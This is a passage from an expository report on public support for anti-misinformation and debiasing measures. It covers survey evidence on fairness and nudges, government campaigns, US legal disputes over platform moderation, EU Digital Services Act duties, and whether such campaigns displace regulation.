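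The least popular measure was a form of friction, a temporary delay for users posting something they had not opened or had barely looked at. Participants rated it the least fair, the least effective and the most intrusive. This counts against the view, held by some designers, that friction is a gentle alternative to removing posts. However, the survey described only a delay, while Twitter's prompt asked people whether they wanted to read an article first, and people may object less to a useful question than to a wait. The ten measures did not include an accuracy prompt.

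Perceived fairness was the best predictor of support. Each additional point for fairness on a five-point scale was associated with 0.58 points more support, compared with 0.34 for effectiveness. King (2025), in *Effective and Practical Strategies for Combatting Misinformation*, asked whether a measure would be fair "when applied to different types of social media users". The same concern applies to accuracy prompts, which might reach one party's supporters more often than another's. But people may call a measure unfair because they already dislike it. To test whether perceived fairness causes support, researchers could tell a random half of participants that a politically balanced panel would choose which sources trigger a prompt.

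Participants preferred measures sponsored by platforms to those sponsored by the government, but the difference nearly vanished once King and colleagues controlled for how fair, effective and intrusive participants thought each measure was. Republicans and independents reacted more strongly against government involvement than Democrats did. The participants came from Mechanical Turk and included twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so overall support was probably higher in the study than it would be in the country as a whole.

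#### Liking nudges but not nudging

People can approve of a specific measure but dislike the general practice. For *Behavioural insights policies in Canada*, Hopkins and Lawlor (2025) asked 2,020 Canadians in August 2023 about 30 nudges in health, the environment and public services. All but four nudges had majority approval. Support ranged from 89 per cent for promoting online renewal of driving licences to 22 per cent for adding a $50 charity donation to tax returns unless people opted out. Average approval was 71 per cent for nudges that Canadian governments had used and 60 per cent for hypothetical ones.

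In June 2024 Hopkins and Lawlor surveyed about 2,000 Canadians on "behavioural insights", the use of psychology in government policy. About half supported it, 30 per cent opposed it and 20 per cent didn't know. When people wrote what came to mind, 38 per cent of the comments were negative and 20 per cent were positive. Hopkins and Lawlor had told them that some people had concerns about ethics and effectiveness, which may have prompted some of the criticism. Conservatives were more negative than liberals and more likely to mention politicians such as Justin Trudeau, then the prime minister.

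A sponsor could get very different survey results for the same debiasing campaign depending on how the questions describe it. "Short videos that teach people to spot scapegoating" might poll well, while "a government programme to correct citizens' judgment" might poll badly. An honest sponsor would include both descriptions in the survey.

In *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (2021), Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people each in Germany, Britain and the United States. In each country, between 64 and 75 per cent found personalised services more acceptable than the collection of the data those services need. This is another reason for the sponsor of a personalised campaign to ask separately for permission to use people's data.

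### Approval and tolerance

People can approve of a measure in a survey without experiencing the interruptions and occasional corrections of a real programme. *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle, 2020) used interviews and diaries to study how people reacted to labels they had seen online. Some found the labels patronising and political, while others welcomed them, especially for people they considered more gullible than themselves. That last view looks like the bias blind spot, and suggests that some support in surveys is for correcting other people. A survey could check this by asking people whether they would switch the measure on for their own accounts.

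Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) found that users rated community notes, fact-checks and warning indicators as both more helpful and more annoying than accuracy prompts, which are less informative. The measures stopped working when the information was wrong.

A lack of complaints doesn't prove that people accept a programme, because they may not know about it. Facebook's users, for example, didn't object to the emotional contagion experiment while it was running. *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* (Saltz, Barari and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,207 Americans in which 49 per cent had encountered some measure against misinformation, but 40 per cent wrongly believed that platforms checked most or all content. To measure tolerance, a sponsor could tell people about a programme, make it easy to leave, and count how many leave or hide its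 messages. People may skip a lesson because they are busy, so a short exit survey would help.

### What governments have tried

Governments have mostly paid for advice and training. The British government's "Take care with what you share" campaign used a short video to explain signs of misinformation and encourage people to pause before they liked, commented on or shared a post. In May 2020 the government also launched "Stop the Spread" with the World Health Organization to warn people about false COVID-19 claims. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) concludes that it is unclear how much such campaigns reduce belief in misinformation or the sharing of it, and that they depend on trust in the authority behind them.

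Governments have also backed inoculation games. The Cabinet Office in London worked with Cambridge researchers on Go Viral!, one of the games in the dispute over distrust. In the United States, the State Department's Global Engagement Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supported Harmony Square, in which players disrupt a peaceful town with political misinformation. Both games appeared in 2020. More recently, Australia's National Science and Technology Council commissioned the framework for misinformation measures in *Information Resilience* (Newman, Ecker and colleagues, 2026).

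Most professional communicators have still not adopted inoculation. To find out why, Nurse and Grant (2026) interviewed 11 Australian biosecurity communicators and collected 34 survey responses for *Practical barriers to using psychological inoculation against misinformation*. Biosecurity communicators help protect the country from pests and diseases, and misinformation can quickly undo their work. If a few farmers believe a rumour that officials are destroying healthy animals, they may hide sick ones and let an outbreak spread.

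On average, the strongest barrier was that communicators didn't know about inoculation or the evidence for it. Some feared that a warning would encourage people to spread the rumour, or make their agency look like a propagandist. They also described leaders as unwilling to take risks. Once they had learned about inoculation they were interested, but they recommended delivering it face to face, perhaps through people the audience already trusted. Face-to-face delivery would lose the main advantage of social media, its low cost per person.

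The sample is small and from one profession, and communicators may be wrong about what their audiences would accept. But some communicators asked for demonstrations in real settings like their own, not just experiments. The request is reasonable because there is little field evidence that inoculation changes what people share.

### The reversal in the United States

In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on disinformation aimed at the American public and infrastructure. Republicans led a campaign against the board and its director, and the department paused the board in May. It closed the board on 24 August, as CNN (2022) reported. Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation* adds that an advisory committee had found no need for a board but said the department must still be able to address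 disinformation that threatened national security.

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued federal officials, alleging that the officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the platforms' restrictions (Howe, 2024, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). The plaintiffs therefore lacked standing to seek an order against the officials. The court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

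Politics, rather than the court, changed the outcome. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its eight-year partnership with American fact-checkers. Sanders and Catalanello (2025), in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the political environment after Trump's election victory and a wish to return to "free expression". On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order against what he called federal censorship. In April the National Science Foundation said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe on protected speech, and cancelled existing grants. These decisions put at risk the independent testing that any future campaign would need.

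The Missouri case ended in March 2026 when the plaintiffs settled with the Trump administration, which already agreed with their main complaint. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and CISA for ten years. They may not threaten to punish Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube for refusing to remove or demote protected speech. The decree covers only the plaintiffs' own posts.

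*Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026) describes the settlement as concluding that the government had censored Americans. The decree quotes Trump's order making that accusation, but it says the agreement is not an admission on any question of fact or law beyond what its text explicitly states.

The decree leaves the three agencies considerable freedom. The CDC could still buy ads that teach people to recognise misleading vaccine claims. It could also tell Facebook that a post is wrong, but it could not threaten the company with new regulation if the post stays up. CISA could legally support another game like Harmony Square, although that seems politically unlikely.

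#### Is debiasing censorship?

The critics charge that officials decide which opinions count as misinformation and then use private companies to suppress them. In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in another case, over the alleged suppression of a Twitter user. One official said that the proper response to speech one doesn't like is more speech.

Supporters of debiasing can accept that principle, because a training video removes no content and a person who sees an accuracy prompt can still share the post. *Four proposals to neutralize social media's threat to democracies* (Keitner and Fish, 2022) similarly distinguishes adding context to a post, which adds speech, from filtering the post out of a feed.

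That is a good defence of videos, prompts and notes, but not of every method. When a platform moves a post to the bottom of a feed, the post stays up, but its author can lose most of the audience. Friction can also reduce the audience, though by less. Even a purely educational campaign can be one-sided in the claims it warns people about. Forcing a platform to carry the government's lesson would also raise a different free-speech problem, because companies have a right not to speak.

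The reply may not persuade people who distrust the sponsor. In April 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered American voters whether they worried more about fake news or federal control over what is allowed. Among Republicans, 52 per cent were more worried about federal control and 45 per cent about fake news. A campaign that teaches without restricting anything might appeal to both groups, but the poll had no question about one.

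### What the European Union requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to companies whose services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks these services pose to elections, public debate, public health and fundamental rights, among other things, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must also undergo independent audits, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

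The Act lists measures a platform might take, including changes to its design or recommendation system and efforts to raise users' awareness. A platform could therefore offer prebunking or accuracy prompts as part of its response to an election risk, but the Act doesn't require platforms to reduce cognitive bias, and a platform could choose other measures. The Act also doesn't make false statements illegal in general. A separate voluntary code on disinformation, which the Commission brought into the Act's framework in 2025, includes commitments on media literacy.

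Several other duties affect how a debiasing programme could work:

- Platforms may not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. This limits dishonest nudges, including well-meant ones.
- They must explain the main factors that rank a feed. A platform that silently moved angry posts down would probably have to disclose it.
- The largest platforms must offer a version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.
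- Users can challenge decisions to remove or demote their posts.
- Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks.

The right to data could help with the measurement problems that made the field studies on X fail, where researchers couldn't tell who had seen a video. But it doesn't entitle researchers to run experiments on the platform, so they would still need the company's cooperation for that.

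Meta has so far continued to use fact-checkers outside the United States. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reports that the company renewed many of their contracts to the end of 2026, often for less money, but still planned to introduce user-written notes worldwide. XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn* reports that Meta had no concrete plans to end the programme in Poland or other European markets. European law may be one reason the programme continues there, but the Act doesn't specifically require fact-checkers.

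### Choosing a sponsor

No sponsor combines public trust, legal power and good data. The table is a rough judgment, since the surveys compare governments with platforms but contain little about universities or charities.

| | Trust | Power to act | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Depends on who governs | Can fund campaigns and make laws, within constitutional limits | Limited, unless the law requires companies to share it |
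| Platform | Somewhat more support than government, but many conservatives expect bias | Can change its own feed and show messages to everyone | Can record what users see, share and skip |
| University | Expertise may help | Needs ethical approval, and usually volunteers or a platform's help | Depends on agreements, volunteers or legal rights of access |
| Charity | May be high in communities it already serves | Can buy ads and work with local groups | Mostly sees the platform's advertising reports |

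King and colleagues cite a 2022 poll in which about 70 per cent of Republicans thought that big technology companies favoured liberal views. Expertise may make a sponsor more acceptable. *Do Europeans like nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) cites research on healthy eating in which people approved more of nudges from experts who seemed to have good intentions. This finding may not carry over to political content, where people disagree about who the experts are.

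Dividing the work would often make sense. A university could design and test a lesson, a charity could adapt it with people the audience trusts, and a platform could randomise who sees it and supply the data. A government could pay through a fund that ministers don't control. The public should still be told who pays, because a trusted charity could lose its reputation when people find out that it concealed funding from a distrusted ministry.

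### Does debiasing distract from regulation?

Even a popular and lawful campaign may be the wrong priority. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that policies aimed at individuals have usually had small effects and have drawn attention away from changes to the system in which people act, such as laws and taxes, that could do more. Companies also have a reason to promote individual measures. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the personal "carbon footprint", which encouraged people to see climate change as a matter of their own habits.

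The objection applies well to social media. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, has backed large prebunking campaigns whose measured effects were small. Such campaigns encourage users to resist misleading content but do not change the business that profits from holding their attention.

Some evidence suggests that measures aimed at individuals can displace stronger ones. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. The nudge seemed to give them false hope of an easy solution. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Climate policy is a different subject, though, and no study described here tested whether a debiasing campaign reduces support for regulating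 platforms.

Supporters of debiasing can also reply that the two approaches are compatible. Keitner and Fish want independent fact-checks alongside monthly "attention receipts", which would tell users how long they had spent on a platform and how much money it had made from them. The receipts could make it easier to introduce a tax on advertising revenue, which they hope would move platforms towards subscriptions, which reward user satisfaction more than time spent.

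The design of the tax matters because the tax changes a company's choice only if a good untaxed alternative exists. Suppose a platform can earn $10 a month in advertising from a user with a feed that provokes anger, or $8 with a calmer one. A 10 per cent tax leaves it with $9 or $7.20, so the angry feed still earns more. But if the platform could charge the same user $9.50 for an untaxed subscription, the subscription would earn more than either feed.

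System changes can also have less effect than hoped. When Facebook cut like-minded content in users' feeds by about a third, their political attitudes did not measurably change. Regulation would not make training unnecessary, because a reader with a subscription and a calmer feed could still follow only people who agree with her and dismiss everyone else.

The risk of displacement is greatest when a sponsor exaggerates what its campaign achieved. "We reached 120 million people" sounds more like a solution than "viewers did about 1.5 per cent better on one question". If the carbon-tax result applies here, publishing both figures would make it harder for a company to use the campaign as an argument against regulation.
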